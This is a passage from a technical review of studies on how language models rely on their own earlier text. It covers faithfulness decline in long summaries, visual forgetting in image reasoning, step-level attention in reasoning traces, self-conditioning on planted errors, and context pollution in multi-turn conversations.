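The last fifth scored lowest in every model except Qwen2.5-7B. The decline in Llama-3.1-8B is not an artifact of the automatic scores, because human raters who checked its long summaries found a much larger drop than MiniCheck did. On average, they judged 87% of the claims in the first four fifths to be in the article, compared with 70% of those in the last.

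Llama-3.1-8B also summarised longer articles. At 16,000 tokens, the drop was 5.25 points. At 12,000 tokens, the published drop is 9.5 points, but the drop calculated from the published scores for the five parts is 3.0. The fourth part had the lowest score at that length.

### Longer outputs and closing remarks

If the model's growing text caused the drop, the drop should be larger for longer summaries. Llama-3.1-8B fits this prediction. The table shows its published drops, averaged over the eight source lengths.

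| Source | Short summaries | Long summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| Scientific papers from arXiv | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| Medical papers from PubMed | 0.0 | 4.8 |
| US government reports | 1.7 | 2.9 |

Other models don't fit this pattern as well. On Wikipedia articles, GPT-4o mini had almost the same drop in short summaries (4.3 points) as in long ones (4.5). Gemma-3-4B had a larger drop in short summaries (7.5 points) than in long ones (4.5).

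Dilution is also a poor explanation for the human ratings. For a 1,000-token article, the prompt asked for a long summary of 200 to 250 words, or roughly 300 tokens. If the model kept to that limit, the article was always more than three times as long as the model's own text. Yet the raters found a drop of 22 points, the same as for 8,000-token articles.

The end of a summary may contain a different kind of sentence from the beginning. In Yang and colleagues' example, a summary about the tennis player Sara Sorribes Tormo, the opening gives her date and place of birth and scores 0.92, while the closing praises her "unique blend of skill", calls her an inspiration to other players and scores 0.47. The article doesn't support the praise, but adding unsupported praise is a different failure from getting a fact wrong, such as writing May when the source says March. The prompt asked for an "engaging"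 summary, which may have encouraged such endings. The scoring could also penalise a correct closing sentence that draws on several parts of the article, because MiniCheck compares each claim with one part at a time.

To test whether all summaries become less faithful towards the end, Yang and colleagues scored human-written summaries of news articles. The scores dipped in the middle and then recovered, while those for Llama-3.1-8B's summaries of similar articles fell steadily to below 0.6, so the decline is not inevitable. However, the human summaries, from the CNN/DailyMail dataset, are lists of highlights, which don't need a closing remark. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the model's scores fall because it relies less on the source or because it adds a closing remark. Scoring only names, dates and figures would be a better test.

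### An attention plot with an unclear direction

Yang and colleagues suspected that the models attended more to their own text as they wrote. They divided the article and summary into blocks of 100 tokens and averaged the attention weights between each block and the first, middle and last sentences of the summary. They report that Llama gives the last sentence nearly three times as much attention as the other two, while Qwen gives all three about the same.

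Their formula describes attention from each block to the sentence, but the causal mask prevents article tokens from attending to a summary that comes after them. Since the plot includes the article, it must show attention from each sentence to the earlier blocks.

On that reading, Llama's last sentence gives some earlier blocks about three times as much weight as the other sentences do. It can't do so for all blocks, because each token's weights sum to 1 and the last sentence has more earlier tokens to divide them among. Yang and colleagues don't report the attention shares of the article and the summary separately, so they can't show a shift towards the model's own text. They also compared only two models, which differ in many ways besides their attention.

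They attribute Qwen's steady scores to its sliding window, which they set to 16,000 tokens. But an 8,000-token article and a summary 30% as long total only about 10,400 tokens, so the window excluded nothing, and Qwen's layers should compute the same attention with or without it.

When Yang and colleagues turned the window off, Qwen's average drop in long summaries still rose from −0.2 to 2.7 points. The drop rose by 4.25 points even for 1,000-token articles, while every score for 3,000- and 4,000-token articles stayed the same. Something other than the window's reach must have changed between the runs. The software may have done the arithmetic differently, since a tiny rounding difference can change one token and then everything after it.

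These differences also suggest how noisy the measure is. Turning off a window that excluded nothing changed the drop by up to 7 points in long summaries and 9.25 points in short ones. Both changes exceed the typical five-point drop, so results for a single article length are unreliable, although averages over eight lengths are steadier. Both Gemma models also had the drop, even though many of their layers have a window of only 1,024 tokens, which is further evidence against the window explanation.

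Whether Qwen is an exception depends on the scoring method. It was one with MiniCheck, and mostly one when a language model judged the summaries. With an entailment model, scores for Qwen's long summaries fell by an average of 4.5 points, compared with 8.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. With ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording, Qwen's scores fell more than Llama's, by 6.4 points compared with 5.8.

### Amplifying the source

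Yang and colleagues also tested four ways to reduce the drop when Llama-3.1-8B summarises 7,000-token articles. AdaCAD, one of two that provide evidence about the cause, is a decoding method that amplifies the source's effect on the probability of each next token. If the endings were weak because the model neglected the source, AdaCAD should have helped them most. Instead, it raised the scores of the first four fifths by 2 to 8 points but left the last fifth at 0.64, so the drop grew from 10.3 to 15.8 points.

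LongWriter, a version of the model fine-tuned to write long outputs, averaged 3,291 words per summary, compared with 834 for the original. Its drop was smaller, at 6.5 points, even though its summaries were nearly four times as long. LongWriter's training also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, but it suggests that length alone doesn't determine the drop.

The most successful method divided the article into chunks of about 2,000 tokens, summarised each one separately and merged the summaries, which reduced the drop to 2.0 points. The method shortened both the source and the output at each step, so the result has several possible explanations.

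### Images fade as reasoning grows

When the source is an image, researchers can easily separate it from the model's own text, because the output contains no image tokens. Yang and colleagues cite earlier studies that found more hallucinations in the later parts of image descriptions and attributed this to attention moving from the image to the generated text. The same concern applies to models that reason about an image at length, where it is called visual forgetting.

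In *Remember-R1*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured the share of attention that went to the image at each step of a response, averaged over the heads of the final layer. From start to end, this share fell more in incorrect responses than in correct ones. In correct responses, the model also named more of the things visible in the image (an average of 20.8 matching keywords, compared with 12.5 in incorrect responses) and kept more attention on the parts of the image that mattered for the question.

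In one example, an untrained model described a blue sphere that wasn't in the picture, then counted it and got the wrong total. This resembles the factory summary, where one wrong statement becomes the basis for later ones.

None of these comparisons shows that lost attention caused the wrong answers, since harder questions may lead to both lower attention and more errors. Dilution also reduces the image's share of attention more in longer responses, and Chen and colleagues don't report a comparison at equal length. The final layer's attention also doesn't show how much image information reaches the answer indirectly, through earlier layers or through words the model has already written about the image.

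### Rewarding attention to the image

Chen and colleagues then trained two models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with reinforcement learning. They gave a reward for a correct answer and three more for using the image:

- **Persistence:** the model gets a higher reward if its attention to the image holds up until the end of the response.
- **Visual words:** the model gets a higher reward for naming visible objects, attributes and quantities, especially late in the response.
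- **Relevant regions:** the model gets a higher reward if its attention to the image falls on the parts needed for the question, again with more weight on later steps.

Another model marked the keywords and regions for 38,657 training examples, and people checked them. The persistence reward is

$$r = 1 + \mu_{\text{end}} - \mu_{\text{start}}$$

where *μ* is the image's average attention share over the first or last part of the response. If the share falls from 0.30 to 0.10, the reward is 0.80. A model could also raise this reward by attending less to the image at the start, which wouldn't help it remember anything.

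The table shows the 3B model's accuracy on MathVista, a benchmark of math problems with images, and its average accuracy across all seven benchmarks in the study.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-3B | MathVista | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.9 | 52.4 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 60.2 | 54.8 |
| All rewards except persistence | 62.2 | 56.5 |
| All rewards except visual words | 62.0 | 55.9 |
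| All rewards except relevant regions | 61.7 | 55.5 |
| All four rewards | 65.5 | 57.6 |

The three image rewards together added 2.8 points to the average, slightly more than rewarding correct answers alone had. Leaving out the persistence reward made attention to the image decay faster and lowered the average by 1.1 points, less than leaving out either of the other two did. These results are better evidence than a correlation, because Chen and colleagues changed the training and both attention and accuracy changed. But the gain is small, they report no margin of error, and training with an extra reward may change more than attention.

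The visual-words reward, which doesn't measure attention, encourages the model to write down what the image contains. This puts information from the source into the model's own text, so attending to that text can help the model use the image if the written details are correct. Insight Replay works in a similar way by restating key conclusions near the answer.

After training with all four rewards, the share of attention on the image still fell as the reasoning went on, but more slowly than in the original model.

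### Wrong answers and the newest step

A reasoning model needs its own text because later steps build on earlier ones, but it matters which parts it uses. In *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning that led to right answers with reasoning that led to wrong answers to the same questions. They studied open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including gpt-oss-20b and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1.

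Instead of raw attention, they multiplied each attention weight by its gradient:

$$I_{t,k} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \left| a^{(h)}_{t,k} \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_t}{\partial a^{(h)}_{t,k}} \right|$$

Here *H* is the number of heads in the layer, and 𝓛<sub>*t*</sub> is the loss for the token the model wrote at step *t*. The product is large if a head attends strongly to token *k* and a small change in that attention weight would noticeably change the probability of the token written. Xu and colleagues then averaged these values over whole reasoning steps and called the resulting measure Step-Saliency.

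In the lower layers, wrong traces drew mainly on the step the model was writing and the steps next to it, while correct traces also drew on the question and several earlier steps. In the upper layers, the influence of the reasoning faded in both kinds of trace, but faster in wrong ones. The final answer then depended mostly on its own words and the last few steps.

This pattern is partly neglect of the source, since the model used the question less in wrong traces. But in those traces it also neglected its own early reasoning steps, so the comparison is largely between recent and older text, whoever wrote it.

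It is also only a correlation. Comparing answers to the same question controls for the question's difficulty but not for the length of the reasoning. A model that has already gone wrong may also write many small calculations, which refer to the lines just above them.

### Restoring the link to earlier steps

Xu and colleagues also used a method called StepFlow to change the flow of information. In the lowest quarter of the layers, StepFlow guarantees a minimum share of attention, up to 15%, to the question while the model reasons and to the reasoning while the model writes its answer. In the top quarter, it adds a scaled-down copy of the previous step's average value vector to the first token of each new step.

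StepFlow raised the accuracy of the 32B DeepSeek distillation on the 2025 AIME competition from 54.9% to 66.7%. It raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b at medium reasoning effort from 62.0% to 69.2%. The attention minimum alone gave 64.5%, and the added vectors alone gave 64.0%.

Two controls make it less likely that any disturbance would have helped as much. StepFlow uses about 35% more computation with the 32B model. Using the same amount of computation for longer outputs raised that model's average over the 2024 and 2025 competitions from 63.8% to 65.0%, while StepFlow raised it to 70.6%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, StepFlow raised gpt-oss-20b's score from 65.2% to 70.3% with the detected step boundaries, but only to 66.8% with random ones.

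These results show that changing how models use earlier text can change their answers, but not that the pattern found in wrong traces caused the errors. Xu and colleagues call that link "suggestive rather than formally proved". One of their worked examples is also doubtful, because the model with StepFlow calculates a ratio of 0.833 and then chooses the option listed as 0.75, which they count as correct.

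By the StepFlow paper's own classification, 72% of the wrong answers that the method corrected came from losing an intermediate result or a condition of the problem. Only 10% to 14% came from a wrong approach.

A stronger link to earlier steps can also preserve a mistake. In one problem, the model dropped an absolute value in its third step and based the next three steps on the result. StepFlow made the model more likely to keep that wrong result. The same could happen in a long factory summary if a similar method strengthened the link to a paragraph that wrongly says May.

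### Several problems in one trace

A model can safely ignore its own earlier reasoning when that reasoning is about an unrelated problem. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested whether such reasoning interferes with solving a later problem. They put several unrelated AIME problems in one prompt, asked the model to solve them in order, and scored only the last answer.

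All five open-weight models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on the last problem when they had to solve others first. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were less affected, though Golikov and colleagues tested them only on one problem alone and on sets of four.

Golikov and colleagues attribute the decline to attention dilution. In three of the open-weight models, they measured attention while the model solved the fourth of four problems. In the middle and late layers, 10% to 16.5% of attention went to the first three problems and the reasoning about them. They interpret this as a failure to ignore irrelevant text.

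The figure is small, however, for the amount of text involved. If each problem and its solution take up equal space, a head with uniform attention would give the first three an average share of

$$\int_0^1 \frac{3}{3+x}\,dx = 3 \ln \tfrac{4}{3} \approx 0.86$$

where *x* is the fraction of the fourth solution already written. The models gave the old problems less than a fifth of that. They were already ignoring most of the irrelevant text, although what remained may still have done harm.

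The experiment shows that solving other problems first makes these models less accurate, but it doesn't identify attention as the reason. All the problem statements come at the start of the prompt, so three full solutions separate the last statement from its own solution. The model may also put less effort into each problem when it has several to solve. Outputs with more problems are also more likely to reach the 128,000-token limit, and those that reached it counted as wrong.

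Golikov and colleagues didn't compare attention in right and wrong answers or block attention to the old reasoning. A direct test would be to mask the old reasoning while the model solves the last problem. If accuracy recovered, the old text would be responsible for the drop.

### When late steps barely matter

The text just before an answer can get a lot of attention without having much effect on it. Ye, Loffgren and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested the effect directly. They introduced an error into one reasoning step, removed all the steps after it, and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer weakened:

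$$\text{NLDD} = 100 \times \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{\lvert m_{\text{clean}} \rvert}$$

Here *m* is the right answer's logit minus the highest wrong answer's logit, scaled so that models are comparable. If *m* falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. A score near zero means the corruption had little effect, and a negative score means it increased *m*.

Ye and colleagues tested DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on bracket matching, logic puzzles and school arithmetic, with 100 examples of each. They use the term "reasoning horizon" for the step where corruption did the most damage. It came 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning, at about the fifth of six steps in arithmetic. Corrupting later steps had little effect or even strengthened the right answer.

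One explanation is that the answer is already settled before the last step, which only restates it. If so, heavy attention to the last step would be weak evidence of where the answer came from.

The models also varied widely in how much they depended on their reasoning. On arithmetic, DeepSeek-Coder and Llama scored above 96. On the logic puzzles, Llama averaged 84.3, DeepSeek-Coder 20.6 and Gemma −52.5. Gemma had its own reasoning in its context but answered 99% of the puzzles correctly without depending on it.

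These results don't contradict those of Xu and colleagues, who studied much longer reasoning, included wrong answers and used models trained to reason.

The test cuts off the reasoning after the corrupted step, so an error in the second of six steps leaves four steps missing, while an error in the sixth leaves none missing. Scores for different positions therefore mix the effect of the error with the effect of the missing steps. Because the model has to answer straight after the corrupted step, the test also can't show whether it would have corrected the error or built on it. For the factory summary, the test could measure how "May" affects an answer given immediately afterwards, but not whether the model would repeat the month several paragraphs later.

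## Earlier replies in conversations and agent runs

Conversation software stores each model reply as a separate message, so researchers can rewrite or delete a reply and have the model answer the next turn again.

Suppose a model has wrongly told a user that a factory closed in May, and the user then asks how many months the workers waited for severance pay. The model could count from May, which carries the error into the new answer. It could also become more prone to errors of every kind, such as miscounting the months, because the conversation already contains one. This general rise in errors is called self-conditioning.

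### A running sum with planted errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested for self-conditioning with a task in which every step is easy. The prompt includes a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user sends one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and replies with the new total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so it tests only whether a model can keep doing the same thing correctly.

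If a model got every turn right with the same probability *p*, the share of runs without any error would fall to *s* after about *H* turns:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this test, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half its runs were free of errors by turn 15. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, half the runs would still be free of errors after 69 turns, so the model's accuracy must have fallen along the way.

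Either the growing context or the errors in it could have caused the fall. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. A turn counts as correct if the new total differs from the previous one by the right amount, so an error carried forward from an earlier turn isn't counted again. If the previous total is 31 when it should be 25, and the next word is worth 10, then 41 is correct.

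Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the history contained more errors. Taken literally, the scoring rule would also penalise a model for returning to the true total, which could exaggerate the effect of those errors. This probably explains little of the effect, because even the largest models couldn't add more than about six numbers in one turn without writing out their steps.

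Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories with errors. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but got worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern the context contains, including a pattern of mistakes.

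### Thinking before answering

Self-conditioning disappeared when the Qwen3 models used their thinking mode. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same at every error rate, even when every earlier total was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task rather than continue the text. The software also deletes the thinking from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn more independently. The models' reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers, which fits the second reason but doesn't rule out the first.

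When models reasoned step by step only because the prompt told them to, their accuracy still fell as the error rate rose. The planted totals in that test contradicted the reasoning stored next to them, so Sinha and colleagues also tried reasoning generated by a program, but accuracy still fell. When they deleted the old reasoning from the history, the models stopped reasoning altogether.

Gemma3-12B also kept going for longer when it could see only the most recent turns, and the fewer it saw, the better it did. Hiding older turns works for a running sum because the latest total is all the model needs from earlier turns. It would fail in a conversation where the user asks about something from ten turns ago.

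Asking the models to check their previous total before continuing helped the Gemma3 models in early turns, but the checks filled the context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the check itself.

Evidence from agent runs is much weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs and looked for agents that kept repeating an earlier mistake. They estimate that self-conditioning resembled the pattern in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (a benchmark for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (a set of household tasks in text form). Since nobody edited these histories, it is unclear whether an agent that repeats a failed search does so because it has seen itself do it before or because it has no better idea.

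### A wrong count that persists

A running total requires a lookup and an addition, and a single score for the whole turn doesn't show which one failed. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored the parts of a similar task separately. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed a ledger of 400 records, each with a short code, two numbers and a random token. For every record, it had to write a counter that rose by one, copy the code and the token, and add the two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. Serval ran the task with 20 random seeds on each of two machines.

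The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps on either machine, but errors in recognising duplicates rose from about 0.2% of steps before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. Some of these errors were missed repeats from 150 or 300 steps earlier, and others were new codes that the model wrongly reported as duplicates. Repeats from 5 or 40 steps back were no harder to recognise late in the run.

Earlier mistakes can't fully explain that rise. When Serval counted only the steps before a run's first error of any kind, the error rate on one machine still rose from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. There were very few errors, and Serval chose this analysis after seeing the data, but the result suggests that a model can get worse over a long run without self-conditioning.

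Serval then changed the model's own text by making the counter 10 too high in the stored copy of one reply, around step 100. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and had not corrected it 20 steps later. Those later steps would all count as correct under the scoring rule for the running sum, because each number was one higher than the last.

The same habit had kept the counter right for 8,000 steps. In that task, the model has to continue from its last number, which appears only in its own text.

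Text inserted just before the reply could disrupt the model's use of a correct number from its previous reply. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before every record, the counter failed at some point in all 20 runs on each machine, while mistakes in addition and copying hardly changed. A list of the codes seen so far, meant to help, also made the counter fail in every run. A longer context therefore doesn't always increase a model's reliance on its own text.

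Adding a line with the last valid count to each record prevented these failures. Over 200 steps with the irrelevant text, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs without an added line, in none with the count added, and in 19 when the added line was neutral text of the same length. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of the 15 runs that got one, five never returned to the right count, and only four stayed right until the end.

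The reminders came from a program that already had the answer, and real systems often have no such program. The experiment also tested only one simple task, in French, on compressed versions of one model family.

### Answering the same question again

In both of those tasks, the earlier replies answered earlier steps. A user may also repeat a question after a wrong answer, for example when the model's code still doesn't run. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) studied how an answer already in the context narrows the model's next replies, an effect they call pigeonholing.

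The researchers placed a wrong answer in one of two positions. In the user version, the user asks a question and adds, "I think the correct answer is", followed by the wrong answer. In the assistant version, the user asks the question, the assistant's turn gives the wrong answer, and the user asks again without commenting on it. This exchange can repeat several times before the model gives its own answer. The researchers planted the assistant's replies, though for coding and maths these usually contained the model's most common mistake.

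The table gives averages for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last row is based on 56 controversial claims and shows how often the models abandoned their usual side when the context contained the opposite view. When no view was planted in the context, they did so less than 5% of the time.

| Effect of the planted answer | In the assistant's turns | In the user's message |
|---|---|---|
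| Fall in coding accuracy | 36% | 45% |
| Fall in accuracy on spatial maths | 37% | 39% |
| Answers that switched sides | 28% | 18% |

Averaged over the two positions, accuracy fell by about 40% in coding and 38% in maths. The coding figure comes from 50 problems per model that the model had failed on its first try, so it may not hold for problems a model usually gets right.

Gemini 2.5 Pro lost accuracy on the maths problems even though it was allowed to think before answering. This doesn't contradict the running-sum results, where a thinking model could ignore its old totals and work out the new step. In the maths problems, the planted answer is a direct claim about the question the model has to solve, and thinking about the question may include thinking about that claim.

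### Repetition, and errors from the user

Repeating the wrong answer lowered accuracy further. Nam and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Depending on the model, average accuracy fell by 10% to 42% after one wrong answer in the assistant's turn and by 24% to 62% after five.

When the models answered wrongly, they mostly repeated the planted answer. On GPQA-Diamond, where each question has three wrong options, a third of wrong answers would match the planted one by chance. Across seven open-weight models, the share that matched ranged from 45% to 87% after two repetitions and from 75% to 99% after ten. The planted options were random, so the models weren't just returning to mistakes they were already likely to make. Confidence also rose. When Gemma-2-9B answered the same question several times, it spread its answers across several options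 at first, but always gave the same one after ten repetitions.

In the coding test, the user's error appeared once and the assistant's appeared five times, so the table of coding and maths results is not an even comparison of the two kinds of error. The scores that Nam and colleagues published for their training experiment allow a closer comparison, with three assistant errors against one user error. The next table shows the accuracy of the untrained models. In each cell, the first number is the average of three benchmarks of knowledge and logical reasoning, and the second is the average of three benchmarks of social reasoning.

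| Model | Three assistant errors | One user error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.2% / 42.6% | 31.8% / 24.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22.2% / 15.4% | 29.0% / 13.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.8% / 45.8% | 62.0% / 38.0% |

In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy was lower after one user error than after three assistant errors. Since repetition generally made assistant errors more harmful, a single assistant error would probably have lowered accuracy even less. These small models therefore don't seem to rely on an answer more when it appears in their own turn.

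The two versions also differ in that a user who asks the same question again without comment may be hinting that the last answer was wrong, which could make the model less likely to repeat it. For the controversial claims, by contrast, the assistant's turn had more influence than the user's, so the balance also depends on the kind of question.

A planted answer can also make a model's replies less varied, even when nothing is wrong with the answer. Nam and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each of 95 open-ended questions from real users. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about 49 different replies per question, but only about 8 when the history contained one of its own replies five times. GPT-4.1's count fell only from about 48 to 46.

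### Training with planted errors

Nam and colleagues then trained the same three small models to answer correctly despite a wrong answer in the context. They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program rewards the model for each correct answer. One group trained with planted errors in the prompts, and a comparison group trained on the same questions without the errors. They trained each model on a single dataset, either school science questions or questions about what other people think and feel. Four of the six test benchmarks were new to the model.

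After three assistant errors, average accuracy was 41% with ordinary training and 56% with training on planted errors. After a user error, accuracy was 33% with ordinary training and 52% with planted errors. Nam and colleagues report relative gains of 43% and 60%, although the published scores give about 38% for the first. Most of the gain came from social reasoning. On the knowledge and logic benchmarks, Qwen3-4B did slightly worse when trained with planted errors than with ordinary training.

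Ordinary reinforcement learning gave little protection and sometimes did harm. After a user error, Qwen2.5-3B answered 72% of the science questions correctly before training, 14% after ordinary training and 92% after training with planted errors. This makes it less likely that reinforcement learning in general is what protects thinking models from self-conditioning, though the models tested were small and answered without long reasoning.

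The trained models also didn't necessarily get better at correcting their own mistakes. Nam and colleagues explain that the training restores the accuracy a model would have had without the planted error. A model that got a question wrong by itself may still not know the answer when it tries again. This kind of training can also teach a model to avoid whatever answer it finds in the context, if that answer is always wrong during training. That would lower its accuracy when an earlier reply was right.

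### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Tests with planted errors don't show how often a model's real replies cause problems. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used test that splits a complete instruction, such as a maths problem, into pieces, and a simulated user reveals one piece per turn. By the end, the model has the same information as if it had received the whole instruction at once. According to a later summary in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026), all 15 models tested did substantially worse when the information came in pieces. Laban and colleagues attributed this mainly to models guessing the missing details and trying to solve the problem too early.

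A premature answer then stays in the conversation as the model's own text. To test whether this does harm, Huang and colleagues took 103 of the GSM8K maths problems and replaced every earlier reply with a placeholder indicating only that the model had responded, leaving the user's messages unchanged. Accuracy partly recovered. In some of the conversations that improved, the model had originally invented a detail in an early turn and kept using it. In another, it had carried a flawed argument through several turns, which led it to declare the problem impossible.

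Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran a larger version with all 627 instructions in the benchmark. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B on function calls, code, database queries, maths, summaries, and descriptions of data tables. On a scale from 0 to 1, receiving the instruction in pieces lowered the average score by 0.137 for Luna, the least affected model, and by 0.224 for Qwen3-14B, the most affected.

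They then replayed each conversation with the same user messages but replaced all the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". This raised the average score by only 0.027, about a seventh of the average loss, so most of the difficulty with instructions given in pieces remained even without the model's own text.

The average change was small, but scores for some tasks and models moved a lot, in both directions. Removing the replies raised scores by 0.223 for function calls but lowered them by 0.133 for code. It lowered DeepSeek V3.2's average by 0.149, while the other four models improved. Among tasks with a simple right or wrong result, it turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. Some of these results might have flipped in a second run even with the replies left in.

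The benchmark also favors leaving out the model's earlier replies. The user's messages together contain the complete instruction, so the replies never contain a fact that the model can't find elsewhere. Removing the replies still made code worse, perhaps because an earlier draft had solved part of the problem.

Replacing replies with one word also makes the conversation much shorter, so Li and colleagues tested longer replacements that repeated the word to match the length of the original reply. In 264 conversations, chosen without regard to how the edit would affect them, short replacements raised the score by 0.069 and long ones by 0.068. The gain came from removing the content of the replies, since shortening the conversation added almost nothing.

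### Changing one reply at a time

Li and colleagues tested which replies matter with a method they call Turn Surgery, which replaces a single reply with "Acknowledged" and has the model regenerate all the later ones. They applied it to each earlier reply in 237 conversations in which the model had done worse when given the instruction in pieces than when given it all at once.

On average across these conversations, 57.6% of the edits made no difference to the final score, 31.5% raised it and 10.8% lowered it. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one edit helped. How far back a reply appeared barely predicted its effect, so deleting the oldest replies first wouldn't reliably remove the harmful ones.

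The 63.7% is less impressive than it sounds. Li and colleagues chose these conversations because they had gone badly, and a second attempt at a failed task often goes better by luck. Each conversation also got about six attempts, one per edited reply. If every attempt had a 10% chance of succeeding for reasons unrelated to the edit, 47% of conversations would have at least one success, close to the 48.4% observed for tasks with a right or wrong result.

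The models ran at a temperature of zero, which should make them pick the same words each time, but their results still varied. Li and colleagues repeated 60 edits that had shown large effects, and only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs. Rerunning the conversations without any edit would show how many of the improvements were due to chance. The average gain of 0.027 from removing all replies doesn't have this problem, because that average includes conversations that had gone well.

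### Attention to the edited reply

Li and colleagues also measured attention inside Qwen3-14B, in one of the few studies to connect the effect of a reply with the attention it receives. The amount of attention didn't differ between replies whose removal helped and replies whose removal changed nothing, which suggests that attention doesn't determine how much an old reply matters.

They also blocked attention to the edited reply, either from the final answer alone or from everything after the reply. The second kind also stops any text in between from passing information from the reply to the answer. In the main set of conversations, blocking had a clear effect only for function calls, and only when it applied to everything after the reply. In a separate set of table descriptions, both kinds of blocking had an effect.

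The hidden states were somewhat more informative. After adjusting for differences between tasks, helpful edits changed the hidden states at later user messages more than edits that had no effect. Pooling all the edits without this adjustment gave the opposite result. Li and colleagues also put the original hidden state back to test whether the benefit would vanish, but the results were inconclusive. None of their internal measures worked consistently across the three kinds of task they examined.

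### How much history real conversations need

Conversations with real users differ from instructions given in pieces because people change the subject and ask about earlier answers. Huang and colleagues took 350 conversations of five to ten turns from two public collections and had four models answer each turn after the first. The models were Qwen3-4B, an 8-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5.2. Each model answered once with the full history and once with each of four reduced versions of it. GPT-5 then judged which reply was better and which stayed more on topic.

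The table counts the models that did about as well with the reduced history as with the full one, or better. The standard was generous, allowing a gap of up to ten percentage points between the confidence intervals.

| History given to the model | Staying on topic | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| All user messages, with each reply cut to a one-sentence summary | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Only the latest exchange | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
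| All user messages, with placeholders for replies | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Nothing before the current message | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

So the models needed something from the earlier replies, but rarely the full text. Summaries worked best, and also made the new replies about 25% shorter. When one user asked a follow-up question about how a training method treats large updates, the model with the full history mostly answered the previous question again, while with summaries it answered the new one.

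Shorter replies may also have benefited from the test's output limit. Qwen3-4B could write at most 1,024 tokens, including its thinking, and the judge often criticized its answers for stopping mid-sentence. Under such a limit, a history that leads to shorter answers would help even if it didn't improve their content.

What users ask partly explains this. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the later user messages as new requests that a model could answer without any history. Replies to these were about equally good whether or not the model saw the old answers. Another 30.5% gave specific feedback on an earlier reply, and 33.1% referred back without specific feedback.

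Old replies were most useful when the user's message referred back to earlier parts of the conversation. With placeholders in place of those replies, GPT-5.2 still won about 30% of the comparisons on these messages and Qwen3-4B about 40%, often because the user's own messages contained enough information to answer from scratch. But some questions can't be understood without the earlier reply. For example, one user asked for citations and then wrote that the second one wasn't working, and a model can't tell which citation the user means without seeing its list.

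In the main comparison, the old replies came from the original conversations, so other models had written most of them. Huang and colleagues repeated the test with each model's own replies in the history. The DeepSeek distillation and gpt-oss-20b then gave better answers with placeholders than with the full history, while GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B still did better with the full history. The DeepSeek distillation's result is uncertain, because it did slightly better with the full history when the judge saw only the final answers and not the reasoning.

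### Context pollution

Huang and colleagues use the term context pollution for errors, content or style that carry over from earlier replies into later ones where they don't belong. In one example, a user who had received code for UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model copied a distance setting from the UMAP code into the new code, where it caused a bug. Without the old reply, the model wrote correct code.

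To estimate how common this is, Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 replies by GPT-5.2 in 150 conversations. It flagged 104 replies (14.3%) across 59 conversations. In 39 of these replies, the largest group, GPT-5.2 kept to the content or approach of an earlier reply although the user had asked for something else. Another 30 reused code wrongly, and 27 repeated a false fact. The researchers checked some of the flagged replies by hand, but the total depends on Claude's judgments, and its confidence in the flags was only moderate.

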